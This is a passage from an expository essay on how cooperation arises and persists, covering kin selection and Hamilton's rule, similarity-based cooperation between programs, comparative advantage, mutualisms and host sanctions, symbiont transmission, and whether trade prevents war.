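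Nuclear strategists call the ability to retaliate after an attack "second-strike capability". The United States and the Soviet Union secured it partly by putting missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not find and destroy all at once. Their cities remained easy to destroy, but deterrence requires only that the ability to retaliate survives, whether it belongs to the victim or to an ally.

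This kind of peace is expensive. Abbink and colleagues note that American defence spending reached 9.1% of national income in 1967. This peace also leaves little room for error, because nothing could undo a mistaken nuclear strike, unlike a mistaken defection that forgiveness can repair. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that it was a false alarm and did not pass the warning on.

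In another version of the rocket game, players earned their money by bargaining with each other, and a strike ended the bargaining. This made strikes less likely, though it did not necessarily prevent arms races. McBride and Skaperdas's model suggests how large the gains from dealing with a rival must be. Suppose each side earns an extra g per round from trade, which ends after a fight. Fighting is then better only if

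δ/(1 − δ) × (e − g) > (1 − φ)Y/2.

If each rival gains at least as much from trade as it spends on arms, the left side can't be positive, so neither rival gains by fighting at any δ. If trade is worth less than that, eliminating the other is still worthwhile when the future is long enough.

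## Genetic similarity: how helping relatives spreads

Repetition and punishment protect established cooperation better than they help it get started. Genetic similarity can get cooperation started, because a gene for helping can spread even when it is very rare if its carriers mostly help other carriers.

### Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives spreads. Suppose pairs play the donation game once, and a gene makes its carriers help. Here b is the number of offspring the recipient gains, and c is the number the helper loses. Let p be the gene's share of the population and r the partners' relatedness. With probability r, a partner has the same version of the gene because both inherited it from a common ancestor. Otherwise, the partner carries the helping gene with probability p.

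A carrier's partner is therefore also a carrier with probability r + (1 − r)p, while a non-carrier's partner is a carrier with probability (1 − r)p. Their average payoffs are

carrier: b × (r + (1 − r)p) − c

non-carrier: b × (1 − r)p.

The difference between them is rb − c, so the gene spreads if

rb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule. The gene's share, p, has cancelled out, so there is no tipping point, and if the rule holds, it holds even when only a few individuals carry the gene.

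In the running example, r must be above 1/3. A parent passes on one of its two copies of each gene, so full siblings have an r of 1/2, and carriers do better than non-carriers by 0.5. Half-siblings have an r of 1/4, and carriers do worse by 0.25. First cousins have an r of 1/8, and carriers do worse by 0.625; b would have to exceed 8 for them to do better. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly said he would give his life for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which, by this formula, carriers would do no better or worse than non-carriers.

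Pairing full siblings reverses the earlier result. With random partners and a base fitness of 5, the cooperators' share fell from 50% to 46% in one generation. With full siblings as partners, cooperators receive help three quarters of the time and defectors one quarter, which gives them fitnesses of 6.25 and 5.75. The cooperators' share rises to 52%. If cooperators start at 1% of the population, their share rises to 1.1% with sibling partners instead of falling to 0.8% with random ones.

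### What relatedness measures

Relatedness, r, is the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper, minus the chance that a non-helper's partner is a helper. If 90% of a population carries the helping gene and partners meet at random, both chances are 90%, so r is zero. Any two people share more than 99% of their DNA, but for the same reason this doesn't give them an r of 0.99. When r is zero, helpers and non-helpers receive the same amount of help on average, but only helpers give something up to provide it.

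The spread of helping therefore depends on a statistical association between helper and recipient at the gene that affects helping. Overall resemblance has no effect by itself. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) point out that researchers have caused considerable confusion by using several measures of relatedness, some based on family trees and others on genes or behaviour. A family tree gives a good estimate of r because common descent is the usual reason for the association, but anything else that brings helpers together has the same effect. The general term for this is assortment. It explains why cooperators survived in clusters in Nowak and May's simulation, where the players had no family trees.

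### How helpers come to meet each other

One way for helping to spread is for animals to recognise their relatives and favour them. *Biased escorts* cites studies of white-fronted bee-eaters, Seychelles warblers and long-tailed tits in which birds gave more help to closer kin. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) found that birds that help to raise others' chicks are less likely to survive. But recognition is often crude. Ants and bees can tell nest-mates from outsiders but typically don't distinguish closer from more distant relatives within the nest. Animals often rely on indirect cues, such as having grown up in the same place, which cuckoo chicks exploit.

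Helping can also spread through visible markers. Suppose a gene, or several genes that parents pass on together, gave its carriers a green beard and made them help anyone else with one. Two bearded strangers would have an r of 1 at that gene, however different they were otherwise. Biologists call this the green-beard effect and have found few examples. In 1998, Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported one in fire ants, in which workers with one version of a gene kill queens that lack it. Green beards are vulnerable because a mutant might grow the beard without helping, and would then do better than carriers that help.

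The third route doesn't require animals to recognise their relatives. If offspring settle near where they were born, neighbours will tend to be relatives, and an animal that helps whoever is nearby will mostly help kin. Hamilton thought this would favour helping, but settling close together also means relatives compete for the same food, mates and places to live.

### How limited dispersal can cancel itself

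Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, compared these two effects. In the simplest version of the model, N females breed asexually on each patch of land. A helper has c fewer offspring and gives the patch b extra ones, shared equally among all N females, including herself. Each offspring stays on its patch with probability s and otherwise moves to a distant one. The mothers then die, and the offspring on each patch compete for its N places.

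Let R be a female's average relatedness to the offspring born on her patch, including her own. Her help has three effects on copies of her genes:

- she loses c offspring, each related to her by 1;
- the patch gains b offspring, related to her by R on average;
- the b − c additional offspring stay with probability s and take places from others, a share s of whom were born on the same patch and are related to her by R.

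The total is

−c + bR − s²(b − c)R.

R also depends on s, because neighbouring mothers are more closely related if their own mothers stayed at home. When Taylor puts the value of R into the formula, the total is positive only if b/N > c, whatever s is. The table shows the running example with four females per patch.

| Chance of staying (s) | Relatedness (R) | Gain through the patch (bR) | Loss through competition | Total, after subtracting c = 1 |
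|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.15 | −0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 1.91 | 1.03 | −0.12 |

In the last row, selection still disfavours helping because more than half of the gain comes at the expense of other relatives. This is true even though relatedness is so high that Hamilton's rule seems to hold easily, with 0.64 × 3 almost twice c. Keeping families together weakens selection against helping but never reverses it. A female should help only if her own share of the benefit, b/N, is greater than c, in which case she isn't making a sacrifice.

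The result depends on when the offspring help each other. If they help just before they disperse, the condition is still b/N > c, but each helper shares the benefit with a much larger group. With two mothers per patch, ten offspring each, b = 3 and c = 1, a helper gives up 1 and gets back only 3/20, but helping still spreads because 3/2 is greater than 1. The offspring are still among relatives when they help, and many will compete elsewhere afterwards.

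Other changes to the model can favour helping. Gardner and West, in *Demography, altruism, and the benefits of budding*, show that individuals that disperse in groups face less local competition and remain among kin. Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, argue that the two effects don't exactly cancel even in Taylor's kind of population. Queller showed in *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) that Hamilton's rule still holds, provided that r measures how much more closely the actor is related to the recipient than to the neighbours it competes with.

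Local competition can even favour harming others. If a patch has a fixed number of places, an animal that injures an unrelated neighbour makes room for its own relatives. Gardner and West show in *Spite and the scale of competition* that spite, behaviour that harms both the actor and its victim, evolves more easily when competition is local.

### Brothers who fight and bacteria that share

In fig wasps, local competition can cancel the genetic benefit of sparing a relative. In many species, wingless males mate inside the fruit where they hatched, and the females then fly away. Males of some species tear off each other's limbs and heads with their huge jaws. West, Pen and Griffin (2002) explain in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* that any mating a male gives up goes to another male in the same fruit, who is on average just as closely related to him as the one he spares. Relatedness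 should therefore make no difference to how much males fight, and across species, injuries showed no significant relationship with relatedness.

Females, by contrast, compete for fruit over a wide area, so a mother gains by producing more daughters and fewer sons to fight over them. This also benefits other mothers in the same fruit, and West and colleagues treat it as a kind of altruism. If N unrelated females lay their eggs in a fruit, the predicted share of sons is (N − 1)/2N, which is 25% for two mothers and 45% for ten. The data fit this prediction very well.

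In 2004, Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling separated the effects of relatedness and local competition in an experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The normal strain releases an iron-collecting molecule that neighbouring cells can also use. A mutant strain uses the molecule without making it. Each population lived in 12 tubes and started with equal numbers of the two strains. The researchers started each tube with a single clone for high relatedness, or two clones for low relatedness. They either pooled the tubes before choosing cells for the next round, so that productive tubes contributed more, or took equal numbers from every tube.

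Producers became significantly more common in only one of the four combinations, high relatedness with competition between tubes. Relatedness also mattered less when competition was local. Together, relatedness, the scale of competition and the interaction between them explained 94% of the variation in the producers' share.

### Testing the rule itself

Field biologists can rarely measure b and c well enough to test Hamilton's rule precisely. Waibel and colleagues avoided this problem by evolving simulated robots. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a wall. A robot that delivered one could either keep a reward of c or give it up so that the other seven could share b. Each robot had 33 genes, which set the connections in a small neural network. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of c to b and ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the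 25 conditions.

Sharing became common wherever r was greater than c/b and rare wherever it was smaller. When the two were equal, robots still shared about half of the items on average, as they had at the start. The rule predicted the outcome even though single mutations often had large effects and the genes interacted in complicated ways, contrary to the assumptions of many derivations of the rule. However, Waibel and colleagues fixed the rewards so that benefits added up, and they formed each new generation's groups from the whole population, which avoided the local competition that makes the rule's simplest form fail. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots given a different task also evolved to help when their partners were clones but not when they were unrelated.

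The best-known field test involves red squirrels, which live alone and chase others off their territories. *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels* (Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues, 2010) reports five females that each adopted an orphan, among 2,230 litters studied over 19 years in the Yukon. Each orphan had two to four potential foster mothers nearby, only one of them a relative, and in all five cases the relative adopted it. The probability of this happening by chance was 1%. In 29 other cases, a mother died and no suitable neighbour adopted her young. Only two of these litters had a relative nearby.

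Gorrell and colleagues also estimated b and c from how litter size affects survival. By their estimates, rb − c was positive in all five adoptions and would have been −0.022 in both cases where a relative did not adopt. This result is impressive but less decisive than it sounds, because two of the five females had recently lost their own litters, so their estimated c was zero. For two others, rb − c was only 0.0002, so a small error in b or c could have made it negative. The evidence that the squirrels prefer to adopt kin is much stronger than the evidence that they follow the formula exactly.

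### Monogamy and the first insect societies

Ants and termites, whose large biomass is part of Vendrov's case, are eusocial, meaning that some colony members give up breeding to raise the young of others. Boomsma (2009), in *Lifetime monogamy and the evolution of eusociality*, explains why this would be easiest to evolve when parents mate for life. An animal is then related by 1/2, on average, both to its siblings and to its own offspring, so selection favours helping if it can raise even slightly more siblings than offspring. If the mother has equal numbers of offspring with two males, average relatedness between siblings falls to 3/8, and a helper has to raise more than four siblings for every three offspring it gives up.

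In 2008, William Hughes and three colleagues tested whether insect societies began this way. They collected data on how often females mate in 267 species of eusocial bees, wasps and ants, then used the species' family tree to infer how their ancestors mated. In all eight lineages they studied, each of which had evolved eusociality independently, females originally mated with one male. High levels of multiple mating appeared later, and only in lineages whose workers had lost the ability to mate and reproduce sexually. By then, workers could no longer leave and start their own colonies, so the lower relatedness caused by multiple mating could not easily break up the society.

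According to Scientific American's *Monogamy and the Queen Bee*, the biologist E. O. Wilson objected that the study left out many lineages that never became eusocial, and that multiple mating could have arisen for reasons unrelated to kinship. The first objection matters because many solitary insects might also be monogamous, which would mean that monogamy is not enough for eusociality. But that objection doesn't explain why all eight lineages started with such high relatedness if relatedness was unimportant.

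### The dispute that began in 2010

Wilson had once been a leading supporter of Hamilton's theory, but in *The Evolution of Eusociality*, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010) rejected it as an explanation of eusociality. They criticised inclusive fitness, the method of accounting behind Hamilton's rule. This method counts an individual's own offspring, leaves out those it owes to its neighbours' help, and adds its effects on its neighbours' offspring, weighted by relatedness. They concluded that ordinary natural selection could explain eusociality without this theory, according to Harvard Gazette's *The ties that bind* (2010). The reply by Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011), *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, had 137 signatories, according to Woodford's *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (2019).

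Part of the dispute is mathematical. In its simplest form, Hamilton's rule assumes that the effects of helping add up. Suppose instead that two half-siblings who help each other each gain an extra 0.5. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping can't spread by this rule, because rb is only 0.75. But carriers do better than non-carriers once they make up more than a third of the population, so there is again a tipping point.

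The rule still holds if its defenders define b and c as average effects in a particular population, calculated by regression. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) uses such a version, in which b and c may both change as helping becomes more common. Benjamin Allen, Nowak and Wilson objected in 2013 that this version is true of any data and so predicts nothing. They are right that predicting what will happen requires knowing how b and c arise, but the same is true of any other model of selection.

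The biological question is whether high relatedness helps to cause eusociality or only results from it. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, re-examined the 2010 model and concluded that relatedness was an important cause. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, called this a distortion of their work. Judging by Queller, Rong and Liao's reply, *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* (2015), the two sides seem closer than their tone suggests. If Nowak and Allen mean only that other factors decide which species become eusocial when relatedness is high in all of them, Hamilton's rule already implies this, because the differences between species then depend on b and c.

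Nowak's group has continued to build models that directly calculate how many offspring each type leaves. Doebeli and Abouheif think these models may explain important aspects of insect societies (*Modeling evolutionary transitions in social insects*, 2016). More recently, Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions have proposed replacing inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the effects of help an individual receives. Wild and West reply that this can count the same offspring twice, once for the parent who received help and once for the helper.

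This dispute doesn't undermine the argument about assortment. In the 2010 model, daughters stay in the nest with their mother, so helpers are among relatives from the start. The two sides disagree about how to calculate the effects of helping and what counts as a cause, but neither has shown that help that reduces the helper's own fitness would spread if it went to random members of a large population who met only once.

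### Do relatives have overlapping values?

Vendrov lists genetic similarity as one way for values to overlap, but Hamilton's rule doesn't require anyone to have values. The rule described Waibel's robots well, and their behaviour was determined by 33 numbers. Selection may also produce animals that really care about their relatives, as many people clearly do, but it acts on the copies of a gene that relatives share.

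That overlap is only partial. In 1974, Robert Trivers pointed out that parents and offspring should disagree about how much siblings ought to help each other. Suppose a child can give up 1 unit of fitness so that a full sibling gains 1.5. The mother is equally related to both children, so selection on her behaviour favours the gift. For the child, the sibling's gain counts for only half as much, or 0.75, so selection on the child's behaviour opposes it. Selection favours the gift in both mother and child only when the benefit is more than twice the sacrifice.

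Even insect colonies have such conflicts. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Because the queen mates with many males, a worker is usually more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and workers eat most of each other's eggs. Cooperation in the hive therefore depends on this policing as well as on relatedness.

Genetic similarity can also make conflict more likely, because similar individuals need the same things. Brother wasps in a fig are about as alike as two wasps can be, but they fight over the same females. Similarity favours cooperation when it directs help towards other helpers, but this benefit can disappear if the recipients are also the helper's main rivals.

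### Similarity without genes

Selfish players who share no genes can also use similarity to cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) consider two people who each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma once on their behalf. Before choosing, each program receives a number showing how different the two programs are. Earlier theorists had shown that programs could cooperate if they could read each other's code, but a single number reveals much less than the full code. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the programs might learn that they came from the same code base.

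Their simplest example has the same incentives as the running example, with b = 3 and c = 1. Each player chooses a threshold for their program, which cooperates if the difference it observes is at most that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero, the error never exceeds 1, and both programs always cooperate. If one player lowers their threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, the gap becomes 0.1. That player's program then cooperates only if the error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. The other program still has a threshold of 1, so it cooperates if the error is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. The player who lowered their threshold saves 0.2 × 1 but loses 0.1 × 3, so they end up 0.1 worse off.

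If a player defects more often, the other program thus defects more often, by half as much. Cooperation is stable if half of b is at least c, which is close to Hamilton's rule with an r of 1/2. But here each player cooperates only because becoming less similar would make the other program less cooperative, not because it benefits from the other's success.

As in repeated games, universal defection remains an equilibrium. Any threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium if both players choose it, and if they both choose 0.5, their programs cooperate only half the time. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem like the one for repeated games, so with a suitable measure of difference, some equilibria are very unequal. But the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the game is symmetric, payoffs add up as they do in the donation game, and the measure meets certain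 conditions, including that a program is at least as similar to its own copy as to any other program.

To see whether programs could learn this kind of cooperation, Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks in a more complicated one-shot dilemma. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. Starting from random settings, they generally ended up defecting, and none of the 26 runs found a cooperative equilibrium. A program benefits from cooperating with similar programs only if the other program already does the same, so the first one to try it among defectors gains nothing. Reciprocators face the same obstacle. Helping relatives can overcome it only because the first helpers' siblings are likely to be helpers too.

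In another 28 runs, the networks first practised against copies of themselves and against random opponents, and learned to cooperate with the copies and defect against the random opponents. They cooperated almost fully after this practice, but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation when they began adapting to each other. Of the 28 runs, 26 reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff across all 28 was about 56% of the way from mutual defection to full cooperation.

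The relevant similarity is in how the programs make this particular decision, just as relatedness concerns a particular gene. Two programs could be alike in most other ways and still treat each other differently. The players also need a measure of similarity that is hard to fake, because a program that could pass for a copy while defecting would have the same advantage as a mutant that has a green beard but doesn't help.

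## Gains from trade and symbiosis: cooperation between unlike partners

Vendrov lists gains from trade and symbiosis, alongside genetic similarity, as ways for the parties' values to overlap. Trade is an odd fit because it usually depends on a difference between the parties. A farmer with spare grain and a weaver with spare cloth can both gain from trade even if they agree only on the price, whereas two people with the same tastes, skills and possessions have nothing to gain from an exchange. People who want the same thing also don't always cooperate. Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V were rivals partly because they both wanted Milan.

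Vendrov's heading covers three relationships that can exist separately. Two villages that want to keep a river clean share a goal, even if they never deal with each other. A fruit grower depends on the bees that pollinate the orchard but doesn't share their aims. A buyer and a seller both gain from trade, though each might easily find another partner.

Parties that want the same outcome can still be tempted to defect, as each village would prefer the other to pay for the sewage works. In the other two relationships, one party's success can be useful to the other, which is probably what Vendrov had in mind.

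### When one party needs the other

Interdependence, s, is how much one party's success rises when the other's rises by one unit. A helper who gives up c to raise a partner's success by b gets back s × b, so helping is worthwhile if

sb > c.

The biologist Gilbert Roberts proposed this condition in 2005. It looks like Hamilton's rule with s in place of r, and in the running example s must also be above 1/3. But in Hamilton's rule the benefit goes to copies of a gene in another body, and the helper may be worse off. With interdependence, the benefit comes back to the helper, so the partners can belong to different species. The partner doesn't have to reciprocate either. For example, healthy bees will pollinate the orchard whether or not they can tell who planted the wild flowers.

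Unlike relatedness between full siblings, interdependence can be very lopsided. A supplier that sells almost everything to one manufacturer might have an interdependence s of 0.8 towards it, while the manufacturer, with dozens of suppliers, has an s of 0.02 towards this one. In the running example, the supplier gains 1.4 by helping the manufacturer, but the manufacturer would lose 0.94 by helping the supplier. Interdependence can also disappear suddenly if the manufacturer finds a replacement. It is negative between rivals for the same customers.

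One party can also depend on another and still treat it badly. A poultry farmer needs hens to live and lay eggs, but gains nothing from improving their lives in ways that don't increase egg production. Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016) found a similar relationship between a single-celled organism and the algae living inside it. The host benefited more from its algae as the light grew stronger, but the algae always did worse than they would have outside the host. Lowe and colleagues concluded that this symbiosis is stable because the host exploits the algae, not because both benefit.

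### Trade when one party is better at everything

A party that is worse than its partner at everything can still be worth trading with. David Ricardo made this argument about countries in 1817, and economists call the principle comparative advantage.

Suppose A and B each work ten hours a day and want both grain and cloth. In an hour, A can make 4 units of either good, while B can make 2 units of grain or 1 of cloth. A is better at both, but gives up one unit of cloth for each unit of grain it makes, while B gives up only half a unit. B should therefore concentrate on grain.

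At first, A and B each spend five hours on grain and five on cloth. Then B switches entirely to grain, while A spends three hours on grain and seven on cloth. B gives A 9 units of grain for 6 units of cloth.

| | A's grain | A's cloth | B's grain | B's cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 20 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Specialised, before the exchange | 12 | 28 | 20 | 0 |
| After the exchange | 21 | 22 | 11 | 6 |

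By trading, A and B each end up with more grain and more cloth for the same hours of work. Any price between 1 and 2 units of grain for a unit of cloth can leave both better off. The gain comes entirely from the difference in their relative skills. If B could make 2 units of either good per hour, A would still be twice as productive, but they could not gain by trading.

Comparative advantage helps explain why the benefit of cooperating, b, can exceed the sacrifice, c. A needs an hour and a half to make the 6 units of cloth, which would take B six hours. But comparative advantage doesn't explain why either party would keep the bargain. If both send their goods at the same time, the exchange is a prisoner's dilemma unless the parties will meet again or someone can enforce the agreement.

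A's possible gain also depends on how much B can produce. In the example, A gains 3 units, which it could make for itself in 45 minutes. The trade therefore isn't worthwhile if bargaining and checking the goods take A an hour. If A became 100 times as productive and B stayed the same, the exchange would still bring A 3 units, but A could make them itself in 27 seconds.

Above all, the example assumes that neither party can take what the other has. Trading brings A 3 units a day, while seizing everything B makes when working alone would bring 15. A would do better by stealing unless it lost more than 12 through fighting, guarding B, or B's refusal to work for a thief.

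B is in more danger if A can take the means of production. Suppose each party's output comes from a workshop that anyone can run for ten hours a day, instead of from its own labour. A could make 40 units a day in B's workshop. If B's ownership is secure, A could rent the workshop for 12 units of grain and 7 of cloth and still gain 21 units, and B would be better off than in any row of the table without doing any work. Otherwise, A could take the workshop and keep all 40 units. The more productive A is, the more it gains by taking it, and Ricardo's argument doesn't rule this out.

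### How mutualisms resist cheating

Many other species trade with each other without contracts or courts. In the discussion under the essay, Vendrov called symbiosis ubiquitous in nature and a good example of cooperation across the boundaries we usually draw between entities. Biologists have found it hard to explain the persistence of mutualisms, relationships in which both species gain.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when many symbionts share one host, as they often do. Suppose a host passes on half of whatever it gains to its symbionts. In the running example, a single strain of symbiont would have an s of 0.5 and gain 0.5 by helping. If ten strains share the host equally, each has an s of 0.05, so a strain that helps loses 0.85 and gives each of the other nine 0.15. Each strain would gain 0.5 if all ten helped, but any one of them can do better by leaving the helping to the others.

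One solution is partner choice, in which an animal leaves a partner that cheats for another. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats about 1,200 parasites a day from the skin of larger "client" fish, but prefers the mucus that protects their skin. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter found that clients with access to several cleaners tend to leave one that bites them and visit another next time. Clients with only one cleaner in their territory chase it when it bites them.

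In 2005, Bshary and Grutter tested whether these responses would make cleaners behave better. They offered cleaners plates with fish flakes and prawn, which cleaners much prefer. When eating prawn made the plate disappear or chase them, cleaners learned to eat more flakes. Nichola Raihani, Grutter and Bshary reported in 2010 that cleaners also punish each other. When a female ate prawn and this ended the meal for both fish, the male chased her, and she then ate less prawn. The male could expect to feed with the same female again, so he stood to gain from punishing her.

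Plants can't leave a bad partner, but some can starve it. Rhizobia are bacteria that live in nodules, swellings on the roots of soybeans and other legumes. They turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, spending energy they could otherwise use for their own growth. Several strains usually infect the same plant, and the plant can't reliably keep out those that provide little or no nitrogen.

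Toby Kiers and three colleagues reported in 2003 that soybeans penalise rhizobia that fix little nitrogen. They made a normally helpful strain "cheat" by replacing the air around it with argon, oxygen and only a trace of nitrogen, which cut nitrogen fixation to an estimated 1% of normal. Using a single strain avoided comparing strains that might grow at different rates for other reasons. They tested whole plants, half of a plant's roots and single nodules. In all three cases, the cheating rhizobia had about half the reproductive success of those that could fix nitrogen.

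The plants seem to have imposed this sanction mainly by restricting oxygen. Within 48 hours, the cheating nodules contained less oxygen and their tissue let less in. When only half the roots had air, both the nodules and the roots grew larger on that side. The plant can therefore put more into useful partners and less into the rest, which helps it even if the bacteria never change their behaviour. People who pay to punish free riders in public goods games often get no such benefit.

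Plants can also sanction rhizobia more severely the less nitrogen they fix. Kiers (2006) adjusted the air so that rhizobia fixed about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the nitrogen they could, and found that rhizobia did better when they fixed more. The plants' sanctions were harsher when Kiers gave them nitrate, another source of nitrogen. This makes sense if a plant that needs its rhizobia less also loses less by sanctioning them harshly.

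Cheats have survived nonetheless, perhaps because they sometimes share a nodule with cooperators. A plant that restricts oxygen to the whole nodule can't then punish only the cheats. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports DNA fingerprinting which showed that shared nodules are common in lupines in the field. Suppose a cheat does half as well as a cooperator when it has a nodule to itself but 30% better than a cooperator when it shares one. Cheats would then spread if they shared more than five eighths of their nodules.

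Sanctions by hosts support Vendrov's argument more directly than the folk theorem does. A plant controls the resources bacteria need to reproduce, so it determines which strains become more common without having to wait for them to settle on a good equilibrium. But this selection favours strains that are useful to the plant, and would do so even if helping the plant greatly harmed them. The bacteria have no comparable control over which plants survive.

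### When a symbiont shares its host's fate

Hosts need fewer sanctions if their symbionts pass from parent to offspring, which biologists call vertical transmission. A symbiont that spreads only in this way is limited by how many descendants its host has. One that spreads by infecting unrelated hosts, called horizontal transmission, may do well even if its present host doesn't.

For example, suppose a mild strain of a symbiont passes to 10 of its host's offspring and infects 10 other hosts. A more harmful strain multiplies faster and infects 20 other hosts, but weakens its own host so much that it passes to only 5 offspring. The harmful strain spreads, because it reaches 25 new hosts in total and the mild strain reaches 20. If the strains could pass only to offspring, the harmful strain would reach 5 new hosts and the mild strain 10. If the harmful strain always infects twice as many other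 hosts as the mild strain, it has the advantage whenever the mild strain infects more than 5.

Experiments have mostly confirmed this prediction. In 1991, James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice reported that viruses that infect bacteria evolved to do less harm when they could pass only from a cell to its daughter cells. The viruses also lost the ability to infect new hosts.

Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999), in *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, alternated vertical transmission with infection of new hosts in f1, a virus that slows the growth of bacteria without killing them. Each period of vertical transmission lasted eight times as long in one treatment as in the other. Viruses that had to infect new hosts more often evolved to produce more copies of themselves and to do more harm.

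The same thing can happen to a partnership that usually benefits both sides. Many jellyfish live with algae that they acquire from seawater. In *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, Sachs and Wilcox (2005) made some algae pass from parent to offspring and others spread by infection. The infectious algae became parasites. They multiplied faster inside the jellyfish and left them at a higher rate, and their hosts grew and reproduced less. However, harming the host also put the algae at a disadvantage, which may help explain why such partnerships survive in the sea. *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum* (Herrera, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) found that bacteria living in amoebae likewise became more infectious and more harmful when they had to reach a new host to survive.

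Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016) found a different result in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, using a virus that made bacteria grow faster under their laboratory conditions. They grew 18 populations under each of several conditions, which differed in how many uninfected bacteria they added for the virus to infect, and moved the populations to fresh plates 20 times. Infected bacteria evolved the fastest growth where the virus could both infect new hosts and pass to daughter cells. Where no new hosts were added, they could recover the virus from only 3 of the 18 populations.

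The viruses and bacteria in those fast-growing partnerships had become better suited to each other, so the viruses no longer benefited the original strain of bacteria when they infected it.

Symbionts that spread only from hosts to their offspring are probably rare, because they easily die out. According to the review *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, almost all parasites that pass to their hosts' offspring can also infect other hosts. Theory predicts that spreading in both ways can still favour milder parasites, because few uninfected hosts remain once a parasite is common, so passing to offspring matters more. *Mutualism in disguise* reports that one mosquito parasite that spreads in both ways even promotes its host's egg production.

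Vertical transmission, from parent to offspring, gives a symbiont and its host a shared interest only in the offspring that can pass the symbiont on. Insects inherit the bacterium *Wolbachia* from their mothers, and males can't pass it on. In some species it kills male offspring, which can leave more food for their infected sisters.

### Does trade prevent war?

Trade can also give one party a stake in the other's survival, if war would end the trade. Liberal theorists of international relations have long argued that states avoid war for this reason. Realists reply that trade also makes states richer and so better able to fight.

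*Make Trade Not War?* (Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, 2008) distinguishes a state's trade with a particular rival from its trade with everyone else. Trade with the rival raises the economic cost of going to war with it, while trade with others lowers that cost by making the rival easier to replace.

In the earlier example of two overconfident states, each expects 55 from a war over something worth 100, so no division can satisfy both. If war would also deprive each of them of trade worth 10, each expects only 45, and they can settle. But if trade with other partners could replace 8 of that 10, each expects 53, and again no division can satisfy both.

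Martin and colleagues tested this on military conflicts between 1950 and 2000. Pairs of states that traded more with each other were less likely to fight, while states that were more open to trade with the rest of the world were more likely to. Because peace also encourages trade, they used several methods to separate cause from effect, and still found the same result.

Partner choice protects a party from exploitation, but the alternatives that make it possible also give that party less reason to spare its current partner. A client fish with several cleaners can easily leave one that bites, and a state with many trading partners can easily leave one that cheats. But each also loses less if one of its partners is destroyed.

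Later studies disagree about trade with the rest of the world. In 2016, Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun used data on the same half-century and found that global openness also reduced conflict. Matthew Jackson and Stephen Nei argued in 2015 that trade promotes peace partly through alliances, because states that trade have a reason to defend each other and less reason to attack an ally. They found that countries that traded heavily with their allies were less likely to fight anyone. The evidence that two states are less likely to fight if they trade with each other is therefore stronger than the evidence that trade with third parties makes war more likely.

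How much each side depends on the other matters too. Albert Hirschman showed in 1945 how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain influence over its smaller neighbours. In 1938, Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's imports and exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Losing this trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany, so only Bulgaria had much reason to make concessions to keep it.

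Heavy dependence can also cause a war if a state expects to lose the trade anyway. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the effect of dependence turns on how much trade states expect in future. Japan depended on American oil in 1941, and when the United States cut off supplies, Japan had a reason to seize oil fields in South-East Asia before its stocks ran out. As with other repeated interactions, trade can deter an attack only if the state expects it to continue.

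### When openness makes fighting worthwhile

Trade with outsiders can encourage violence even when the rivals don't trade with each other. In *Trade openness and the settlement of domestic disputes*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015) model two groups in one country that contest its oil-producing land. The groups can use their labour to make butter or arms, and they trade oil and butter with the rest of the world. As in McBride and Skaperdas's model, a fight is destructive but spares both sides the need to arm in later rounds.

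The effect of trade depends on how it changes the price of oil. If trade makes oil more valuable, the groups spend more on arms, so each would save more by eliminating the other as a rival. The table gives a simplified example, with all values measured in butter. Each group has labour worth 100 and spends a fifth of the oil's value on arms, if it has enough labour. A fight destroys a fifth of what both groups produce in that round, and δ is 0.5, so they expect one more round.

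| Value of the oil | Arms per group | Loss from a fight | Later saving on arms | Better for the two groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 46 | 20 | Settling |
| 100 | 20 | 52 | 40 | Settling |
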